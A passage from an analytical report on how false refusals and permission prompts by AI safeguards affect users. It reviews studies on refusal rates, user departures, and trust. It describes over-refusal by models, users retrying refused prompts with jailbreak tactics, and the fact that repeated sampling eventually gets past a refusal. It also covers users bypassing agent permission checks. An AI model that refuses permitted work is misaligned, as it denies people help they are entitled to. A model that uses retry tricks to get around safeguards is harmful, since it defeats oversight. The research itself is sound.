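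The models failed to help with 75.4% of requests to get around bad rules. Many of these requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models also failed to help with 59.6% of the rest. In more than half of all cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they often declined anyway.

Refusing less often would not solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to get around bad rules, the highest share, but also with a third of requests to get around fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with about a tenth or less of the requests involving bad rules. Gemini and Claude models were best at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones, though none did it well.

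The 75.4% figure overstates how often models left users without help. It includes answers that offered sympathy or general information, or directed the user to legal channels, and a tenant with a strong discrimination case may do better with a lawyer than with a workaround. The invented requests also included enough facts to show that the rule was bad, whereas in real use a model has only the tenant's account and no way to check it with the landlord.

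The argument is also a problem for anyone who already thinks AI companies hold too much power. A model that helps people break only unjust rules has to decide which rules are unjust, and its developer shapes how it decides. Users who disagree about abortion, taxes or immigration would have a new reason to question the company's authority to make that judgment.

### The case for letting companies decide

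The simplest reply is that an AI company is a private business, so it can set its own terms, and a user who dislikes them can go elsewhere, as the developer did. Abiri answers that firms with this much influence over what people can learn and do are exercising public power, whatever their legal status. Abiri argues that even a good appeals system would not settle the matter, and gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's power to make them. Abiri wants legislatures, regulators or other recognised public bodies to adopt the most important rules.

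Public rules can also affect people who had no part in making them. A programmer in Estonia has no say in a law passed in Washington, and Abiri concedes that people in different countries would rarely accept a single global set of rules. An elected government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 away from everyone in June.

Research on procedural justice also gives some support to the private-business reply. In an experiment that Tyler and Mentovich describe, a researcher wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated Berkeley students disrespectfully. The students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was from Berkeley. People seem to care most about fair treatment from authorities in their own group, and Katsaros and colleagues note that people focus more on outcomes when dealing with outsiders. If users see an AI company as just another supplier, they may care mostly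 about whether they get an answer, and the error rate would be the main problem.

Another defence is that some restrictions protect people who are not in the conversation. Tyler and Mentovich point out that smoking bans became easier to justify once people recognised that smoke harms bystanders. A refusal to explain how to culture a dangerous virus can be justified in the same way. The possible victims are not in the chat, so a process that gave only the user a say would be one-sided. This defence works only if the refusal plausibly protects somebody.

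Companies also have a reason for secrecy, because publishing exactly what triggers their filters would help attackers evade them. But legitimacy may not require that much openness. Abiri asks for stable principles in plain language, short explanations of decisions with serious consequences, and a credible way to appeal. Anthropic's four published categories of cybersecurity requests partly meet the first request, although the company wrote them itself. Appeals are harder to offer safely, since attackers could use them too and learn from the replies.

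### Whether fewer errors would be enough

Both this view and the view that false alarms erode safeguards can explain why a user is angry, but they imply different remedies. If users object to the false alarms, acceptance should recover as these become rarer, even if the company explains nothing and hears no appeals. If they object to who decides, a fair hearing should help even at the same error rate, and making the safeguard more accurate but no more open should restore little acceptance.

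An experiment could separate the effect of the error rate from the effect of who decides by giving one group of users fewer false refusals, a second group a clear reason and a quick human review, a third group both, and a fourth neither. None of the studies here did this. The Twitter survey comes closest, and its results suggest that each change would help.

The difference may hardly matter to most people. An accurate safeguard would almost never refuse someone who asks only plainly harmless questions, so they would have little reason to think about who controls it. The difference matters far more to the vaccine researcher, because a more accurate filter would still block them.

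## Whether false refusals drive users away or lower their trust in other answers

If an AI model refuses a biologist's harmless question, the biologist might take the question elsewhere, possibly to a less guarded model, or might keep using the first model but trust its other answers a little less. That loss of trust would resemble what Dixon and colleagues found in their gauge experiment, where false alarms also made students rely less on the alarm when it was silent.

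### Whether users leave the conversation

AI models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. If two people send the same prompt and chance determines which one gets a refusal, a difference in what they do next is probably due to the refusal.

The conversations took place between April 2023 and July 2025, on a research demo where people tried out many models and on a free website that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev kept only the prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because models rarely refuse the rest. An AI judge marked whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev checked whether the user sent another message.

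One prompt asked for an episode of a cartoon series in which a girl hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. It appeared in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it in nine of them. Exact repeats like this are too rare to settle much, so Kireyev also used a statistical model to predict, from a prompt's content and risk score, how likely its sender was to continue after an answer. For one of the nine refusals, the prediction was 29%. That user sent nothing more, so the conversation counted as 0 minus 0.29. The overall estimate averages these differences and corrects for errors in the predictions:

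effect of a refusal = average of (what users did after a refusal − what they would probably have done after an answer)

Without this adjustment, refusals can seem to drive away many more users than they do. Users of Koala-13b, a small open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjustment reduced the difference to 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply.

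Kireyev had enough data for 13 reasonably precise estimates, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal clearly made users less likely to send another message. The percentages in the middle columns below are calculated from Kireyev's estimates.

| Model | Users who continue after an answer | Users who continue after a refusal | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
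| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 34% | about 17% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | about 28% | about 14% | 13.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | about 30% | about 18% | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | about 31% | about 21% | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | about 18% | about 10% | 7.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | about 30% | about 22% | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, riskier traffic | about 10% | about 7% | 2.9 |

So a refusal cut the chance of another message by between a quarter and a half. Still, few conversations were lost in total. In the ordinary traffic, GPT-4o refused 540 of the 5,822 prompts that had a risk score. With a drop of 7.6 percentage points, about 41 of those 540 conversations would have continued if GPT-4o had not refused.

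The other six estimates showed no clear effect, but they are weak evidence that refusals do no harm. With GPT-4.1-mini, fewer than 2% of users would have continued even after an answer, and with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic about 3% would have, so refusals could drive very few users away. The best estimate for Koala-13b was a drop of 3 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. For GPT-4o-mini on riskier traffic, it was a drop of 5 points, with a margin that easily includes zero. Llama-13b, which had no training as a chat assistant, showed no drop. Kireyev thinks this may mean that users mind refusals mainly from safety-trained models, but Llama-13b did show a small drop when a different AI judge labelled the refusals. The sixth estimate was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose users kept trying after refusals.

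The method's main weakness is that a factor missing from the prediction, such as a writing style typical of people testing the model, could affect both refusals and departures. For six of the 13 estimates, such a factor could overturn the result only if it tripled the odds of a refusal, which seems unlikely, but the other seven estimates are less secure.

Departures are harder to interpret. A user who ends a conversation after a refusal may have wanted help with a crime and given up, as the safeguard's designers hoped, or may still be using the service, having pasted the same prompt into a new window. Kireyev gives an example of one user who sent an identical question about a war game twice in a month, got one refusal and one answer, and continued only after the answer. The refused conversation counts as a departure even if the second attempt came a minute later.

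The prompts also mix well-known jailbreaks, which justify a refusal, with harmless requests such as the cartoon episode, and Kireyev does not estimate the two groups separately. Harmless users might be more likely to leave because the refusal insults them, or less likely because they expect a better explanation to work. The results therefore support the claim that refusals end some conversations, but do not show how many of those conversations were with harmless users.

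The models are also all at least a year behind those now in use, and Kireyev studied refusals written as replies in the chat. When a Claude Fable 5 user's question triggers a classifier, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead, which gives them less reason to leave.

### Users who try again

The only sizeable estimate in the other direction came from riskier traffic to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users there seemed 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message after a refusal, although the margin of error runs from a drop of 6 points to a rise of 22. Kireyev found that 78% of the follow-up messages containing text repeated, reworded or escalated the refused request. About 17% used jailbreak tactics, compared with under 5% of messages after an answer.

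Another 41% of messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent rise shrank to 1.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. A few very persistent users probably account for the apparent rise.

Retrying was also common with the other models. Across all 13 groups, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request, 20% tried jailbreak tactics, and 8% complained. Only 10% changed the topic. A user who stays after a refusal is therefore usually still trying to get the request answered, and a company that counted these messages as a sign of satisfaction would be misled.

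The randomness behind Kireyev's method also gives users a good reason to retry. If a model refuses a prompt a share q of the time, and each attempt is independent, then:

chance of at least one answer in n attempts = 1 − qⁿ

If a model refuses a prompt nine times in ten, as with the cartoon prompt, a user who tries seven times has a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. People who discover this have learned to disregard refusals, much as the first view predicts, but they may have learned it because trying again worked, whether or not the refusals were false. With a separate classifier that always scores the same text the same way, repeating a prompt would no longer help, though rewording it still could.

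In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour with newer models. They studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026, using summaries that Anthropic produced with its own tool and supplied to them. After a refusal, some users pressed on by claiming urgency or authority, or by appealing to emotion, but the researchers do not say how many. Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with some kind of friction, but that friction was mostly misunderstandings and mistakes rather than refusals. The researchers also could not see when someone closed the chat and went elsewhere.

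Neither study shows that people retry more after a history of false refusals. Kireyev looked only at what happened after the first reply in a conversation, so the results don't separate users refused for the first time from those refused many times before.

### Whether people trust the other answers less

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether refusals damage trust in a system's other answers. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States saw 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, each followed by what looked like a live AI reply. The researchers had prepared the replies beforehand with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had deliberately made half of the answers wrong.

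One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. Each refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. In one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups, the refusals also gave a reason, either that the system had not found enough information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they had some idea which answers were wrong, rating those about 0.8 points lower for accuracy.

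Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The smaller rise, from 1.24 to 1.41, could be due to chance. People who saw two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while those who saw four read each of them twice. Reading the same reason again may have annoyed the second group more than the number of refusals did. If so, more varied or specific reasons could keep working for longer, and a company with a high refusal rate might still benefit from giving them.

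The refusals did not reduce trust in the other answers. People in all five groups gave those answers similar ratings for accuracy, satisfaction and how confident the AI seemed. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower with two explained refusals (3.21) than with none (3.38), but low ratings for the refusals themselves account for the difference. Sixteen answers averaging 3.38 and two refusals averaging 1.91 would give an overall average of 3.22.

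Participants' trust did not rise either, although a system that declines to answer when it is unsure could reasonably earn more confidence in the answers it does give.

At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy and useful and whether they would use it again. Ratings did not differ between groups overall, but people with a high need for closure (a strong preference for definite answers over uncertainty) favored the system that never refused. Those one standard deviation above average on this trait rated it 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the systems that did refuse. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so if they switch to a system that always answers, they are the users most likely to be misled by its mistakes.

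With about 120 people in each group, the study could have detected quite a small loss of trust but did not. This counts against the idea that doubt about refusals quickly spreads to everything else a system says. But half of the answers were wrong in every group, so participants already had reason to doubt the system, and a few refusals may have added little to that doubt. Refusals could reduce trust more in a model that people had found reliable.

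Participants also saw few refusals, at most four in a session of about 17 minutes, whereas the students in the gauge experiment heard 32 false alarms. They did not need the answers for anything, and they could not rephrase a question or switch to another model. Because the replies came in random order, the researchers could not test whether people trusted an answer less just after a refusal.

The most important difference is the reason given for refusing. These refusals cited a lack of reliable information, which is a limit of the system, whereas a safety refusal can suggest that the user has bad intentions. They still resemble false refusals in that all the questions were harmless.

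### Whether safety refusals are worse

Votes on the website Chatbot Arena suggest that users mind ethical refusals much more than technical ones. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morals, while a technical one cites something the model cannot do, such as look up today's gold price. Visitors to the site send a prompt to two AI models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single prompt. He trained a classifier on 3,500 replies he had labelled by hand, and it identified the type of reply correctly for 88% of a test set.

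| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won 13% of the time against a normal answer, and ethical refusals won 4%. Stronger models may refuse more or less often than weaker ones, which could skew these win rates. Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for features of the replies such as length. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by about 21. Unlike Kireyev's comparison, the adjustment does not hold the prompt constant. The two kinds of refusal usually follow different sorts of prompt, so some of the difference between them may come from what people asked.

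About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal did not trigger OpenAI's moderation tool. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of contests and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Voters seem to have been somewhat more forgiving when the danger was plausible. They still preferred the other reply far more often in both cases, so most of the penalty has little to do with whether the refusal was false.

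*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on refusals, found that people reacted negatively to every style of refusal, but least negatively to partial help. People with a malicious purpose reacted worse to a refusal than people with a harmless one. If a company judged its safeguards by complaints, most of those complaints could come from people it was right to refuse.

Votes measure preference between two replies, which is different from trust. A voter may prefer a model that explains how to pick a lock and still think the other model's maker acted responsibly in having it refuse. Votes also don't measure whether the person would believe the refusing model's next answer or use that model again. Voters often see the refusal beside a full answer, whereas in ordinary use they would have to look for one elsewhere. And many people visit the site to test models, sometimes by seeing what the models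 will refuse.

The Arena votes are more informative about whether refusals tempt users to leave. If one model refuses and another that will answer is one click away, most people would rather have the answer. Ordinary use may be similar to the Arena for someone who already pays for two AI products.

The result from Nahar and colleagues may not extend to ethical refusals, because the refusals they studied were technical in Pasch's sense, the kind that voters minded less. If people resent ethical refusals more, those refusals could affect their view of the whole system even though technical ones do not.

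Interviews offer some support for this. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used AI models for mental health support. One had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age when the model said it could not give medical advice. He no longer felt supported, and became unsure what the system would do with what he had told it. His loss of trust extended beyond the refused request, but it concerned privacy and loyalty, so a rating of the next answer's accuracy might not detect it. The interviews also cannot show how common this reaction is, because they covered only six people, all of whom had volunteered to discuss a sensitive subject. Users who treat a chatbot as a friend may also take a refusal more personally than someone debugging code.

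### Whether the effect builds up

Within a single session, the evidence that false refusals annoy people and make some leave is stronger than the evidence for a cry-wolf effect. Kireyev did not follow people from one refusal to the next. Nahar and colleagues came closer to testing for the effect by varying the number of refusals, and found that people were about as dissatisfied with an unexplained refusal whether they saw two or four. But participants could only rate the refusals, so the experiment could not show whether people would have stopped obeying them.

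The damage from false refusals could build up over weeks even if a single session shows little of it. One user may close a chat after a refusal and return the next morning, while another may finish the session but cancel a subscription a month later, after the tenth refusal. Kireyev says the method measures whether users leave a conversation, not whether they close their accounts.

Studies of other kinds of chatbot offer some hints. Kireyev cites a study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. This suggests that customers who leave do so quickly, but on its own it doesn't show that the failures made them leave, because customers who stayed may have had just as many. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would try a customer service chatbot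 again after a negative experience. However, people often act less drastically than they say they would, and someone annoyed with a shop's chatbot can usually phone the shop instead.

App ratings are also hard to interpret. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a website critical of AI, the Gemini app's average rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in reviews written after an August 2026 update, which users said had made the filters stricter. But reviewers are often the angriest users, the update may have changed other things, and people who leave bad reviews may keep using the app.

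Even when a user is known to have turned to another chatbot, it can be hard to tell whether a refusal drove them away. After ChatGPT refused her requests, one person Tang and colleagues interviewed turned to Gemini, which she said could not go as deep as she wanted but at least gave some guidance. Two others came to accept that ChatGPT had refused for a reason, although one still felt that nobody could help. A count of closed accounts would miss all three reactions if these people kept using ChatGPT for other tasks.

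AI companies have records that could answer much of the question. Anthropic, for example, loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026. It could compare biologists whom the safeguards had often blocked before the change with users in fields where the rules stayed the same. If false refusals drive people away, the biologists' cancellation rate should have fallen relative to the other group's. The company would need to account for other changes in the same weeks, such as new models from competitors, and to publish the result even if it was unflattering.

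Outside researchers could test trust over a longer period. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomised experiment on wellbeing with 981 people. A trial of the same length could give volunteers a reliable assistant for their real work and randomly vary how often it refused harmless requests on safety grounds. The researchers could then measure how often volunteers switched to another model and whether they checked the assistant's other answers more. They could also include a few clearly justified refusals, to see whether people who had met many false ones were more likely to try to get past the justified ones.

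## Whether repeated interruptions lead users to stop checking or go around safeguards

Web browsers interrupted people with safety warnings long before AI agents existed. Most of these warnings, like permission prompts, let users continue anyway, so browser makers can count how often users do.

### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in May and June 2013. Some appeared when a site was on a list of those known to spread malicious software or trick people into revealing their passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity. That can mean an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site incorrectly.

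| Warning | Users who continued in Firefox | Users who continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Password theft (phishing) | 9% | 18% |
| Unverified site (SSL) | 33% | 70% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many SSL warnings were probably false alarms. People heeded the malware and phishing warnings more often, which is consistent with the chemical-plant experiments.

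Chrome's 70% click-through rate may partly reflect people dismissing the same false alarm repeatedly. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but visited a second site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Akhawe and Felt also saw signs of fatigue. Chrome users continued past 82% of warnings about the most common SSL error, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates, and they decided faster when they saw the common error. But Akhawe and Felt could not tell from their records how often each error was a false alarm, so users may have had better reason to dismiss the common one.

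Repetition can also weaken people's response to accurate warnings, an effect psychologists call habituation. In an experiment published in 2018, researchers had 102 students at an American university install and rank phone apps over three weeks. The students saw about five permission warnings a day and were told to reject any app that asked to do certain things, such as delete their photos. They rejected 87% of these apps at the start and 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Changing the design did not make the warnings more accurate, so habituation probably caused some of the decline. But none of the apps did any harm, and some students may have decided that the warnings did not matter.

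Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day, so any precaution that takes more than a second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley knew of no case in which an SSL warning had saved anyone from harm, and concluded that essentially all the warnings users saw were false alarms.

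The click-through rates from 2013 are out of date. Google has since redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of page visits in Chrome that used an encrypted connection also rose, from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Google therefore planned to have Chrome warn people by default, from October 2026, before their first visit to a public site without an encrypted connection. In a trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week, partly because Chrome did not repeat the warning for sites people visited regularly. But permission prompts now, like SSL warnings in 2013, appear often and rarely signal a real danger.

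### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and suggested that many of these users were clicking by reflex. Anthropic had reported a figure of 93% in an earlier post.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because a careful user could also approve 97% of them. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous command, a user who rejected only those commands would approve 99.9% of prompts. Real users rejected 3%, so if danger is that rare, nearly all the commands they rejected were safe. Perhaps they rejected them because the agent was going about the task in the wrong way.

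Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents one for approval, which shows that users do not approve everything the agent proposes. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wants, and unsatisfactory plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands. Users would therefore reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

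Herley's arithmetic may explain why someone would choose not to read the prompts. A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day and spends an extra ten seconds on each loses about 17 minutes a day, or roughly 60 hours a working year. Careful reading saves time only if it prevents more than 60 hours' worth of damage. Deleting a company's customer database could easily do more damage than that, while a hobbyist with good backups might never lose so much. The damage may also fall mostly on an employer or its customers, not on the programmer who spends the time reading.

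### The planted commands

Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from an experiment that measured responses only to dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

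The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that now makes this decision for many users, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains little of this failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 180 commands instead of 143. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands.

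Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, either. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous command appeared may have been the fastest workers, and so the least careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the timing of the command, or how many testers saw it that late.

The testers also were not protecting their own work. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 laboratory study in which 53% of participants overall clicked through an SSL warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later study, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but with an effect of this size they would still catch far fewer than auto mode.

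A system that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so a test also needs to count the safe commands blocked. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment. In the earlier post, it said that auto mode had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at the company. However, auto mode also missed about nine of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

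Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

The company designed these tests, sells the product, and published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default. The tests are good evidence that people often miss dangerous commands in permission prompts, but weaker evidence of how much worse people are than auto mode at catching them in ordinary work.

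### What independent studies found

University researchers Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

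Programmers who reviewed code carefully did not seem much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

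In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 34% of the 107 survey participants who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. One programmer said that reading each request defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Yet 77% said they checked a request more closely if it would write or delete something or give the agent greater powers. If they do, they behave more like the Swedish emergency staff, who answered severe alarms quickly and let minor ones wait, than like people who have stopped paying attention to alarms. Anthropic's testers seem to have been less selective, since most approved a clearly dangerous command. Either the test gave them too little reason to care, or people overestimate how well they notice the requests that matter.

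The best evidence that people can be effective reviewers comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent carrying out 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about.

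Based on Yan's figures, the people who judged every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with about 54% for the AI reviewer and 40% for the group with rules. People may have done better here than in Anthropic's study partly because the sessions were short and the actions familiar. Unrequested actions were also much more common, at seven in 18, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session. Real prompts are probably more like those in Anthropic's test in this respect.

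Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better checking. The group with rules answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved more of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected.

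None of these studies followed the same people as they gained experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for a related task, using records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, mostly in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also wrote fewer comments on the code. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

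Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether reviewers missed more faults as they gained experience.

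Unclear approval prompts may do as much harm as frequent ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, links 31 of them to prompts that did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything. Users who read that prompt carefully still learn little about what they are approving.

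### Turning the prompts off

Users who tire of prompts can turn them off, which is easier to measure than inattention. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing certain commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Overall, 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or turned off prompts for such commands.

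These figures are the clearest evidence in this area that people go around an AI safeguard. They record what users did rather than what they said they might do, but they don't show why. The analysis of user reports found that people who turned off the prompts accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of them a session. It linked automatic approval to 80 of the 290 reports, but we can't tell from this how dangerous automatic approval is without knowing how many people used it and had no trouble.

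Some users have a good reason to bypass the checks. A programmer can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it cannot reach anything valuable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of the programmers said they were more willing to grant permissions there. A bypassed session in a sandbox could be safer than a session on a work computer whose owner approves everything. Anthropic does not say how many of the bypassed sessions ran in a sandbox.

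Other users may have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching works only if the user notices a problem in time, and some commands do their damage in a second.

### Moving to less restricted models

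When an AI system refuses a request, the user may go around the safeguard by using another model. In two cases described earlier, a developer finished a blocked security fix with openly downloadable models, and a woman took her questions from ChatGPT to Gemini. These cases show that some users switch models, but they don't establish how often.

Stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behavior. One founder, for example, reported that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude. Votes on Chatbot Arena do not show which model people went on to use.

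Programmers could easily switch tools. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% used at least two AI coding tools and 74% used at least three. But people with several tools move between them for many reasons. For example, 39% often reached a usage limit before finishing a task. Switching after a refusal is therefore hard to interpret, because the programmer might have been about to switch anyway.

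A company that passes requests to several AI models could measure the effect of refusals by counting how often customers send a blocked request to a less restricted model within a few minutes, and comparing this with how often they switch after an ordinary answer to a similar request. To find out whether false refusals have a lasting effect, it would also need to check which model those customers used for later, unrelated work.

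The growing use of Chinese models in the United States is weak evidence that refusals drive customers away. Many of these models have downloadable weights, so a company can run and modify them itself. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, attributes the trend to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. A company that switched for those reasons may end up with weaker safeguards, but fewer false refusals from American models would give it little reason to switch back.

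## Whether anger at one safeguard lowers public support for others

A customer who leaves an AI company over its refusals may still support strict AI laws. Disliking a refusal, distrusting the company and opposing AI safety rules are different reactions, though people often confuse them. Someone who dislikes a refusal can blame a clumsy filter rather than the company, and distrust of the company can lead people to want the government to regulate it.

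A false refusal reduces a person's support for safety rules only if it makes them distrust the company and that distrust turns them against the rules. Only some people will have each reaction. Suppose 30% of adults get a false refusal in a year, a third of them come to distrust the company, and a fifth of those turn against safety rules. Support for the rules would then fall by at most two percentage points, which most polls could not detect. If distrust led other people to want more regulation, support might not fall at all.

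### The NHS COVID-19 app

Public health provides a test on a much larger scale. In September 2020 the National Health Service launched a phone app in England and Wales that used Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby. When a user reported a positive COVID test, the app advised their close contacts to isolate at home, though they were not legally required to. Like an AI refusal, this advice mainly protected other people, while the burden fell on the person who followed it.

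In July 2021, infections rose steeply just as the government was lifting the last restrictions in England. The Covid-19 app sent more than 350,000 alerts, or "pings", in a single week, according to Ng's article in The Independent, *‘What’s the point?’*. Newspapers called this the "pingdemic". PoliticsHome's *The Government Doesn't Know How Many People Have Deleted Covid-19 App* described staff shortages in supermarkets and transport as more than 500,000 people isolated.

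Reports of mass deletion followed, but nobody had a reliable count. A July poll by Savanta ComRes (2021) suggested that one in five people who had installed the app had deleted it. YouGov put the figure at one in ten, according to The Mirror's *Scientist behind NHS Covid app begs people not to delete it*. Deletions had been rising before the surge. BBC News' *Are lots of people deleting the NHS Covid app?* (2021) cites surveys in which 5% to 7% of people who had downloaded the app said in late 2020 that they had deleted it, and 8% to 11% said so in May and June 2021.

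The app's own data are more reliable. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that the number of phones actively using the app fell 19%, from 18 million in early July to 14.6 million in late September. The number with contact tracing switched on fell 24% from its peak in late June, to 10.6 million. Kendall and colleagues think the alerts and bad press may have caused both declines.

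However, 14.6 million was more than the 13.5 million of the previous December. Use had grown in the spring, when visitors to some venues had to leave their details and the app made that easy. That requirement ended in England in July, so many people who dropped the app may no longer have needed it. The same change could explain much of the fall in new downloads, from 342,483 in the first week of July to the just over 125,000 that LBC reported for the week to 4 August.

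### Why people gave up on the app

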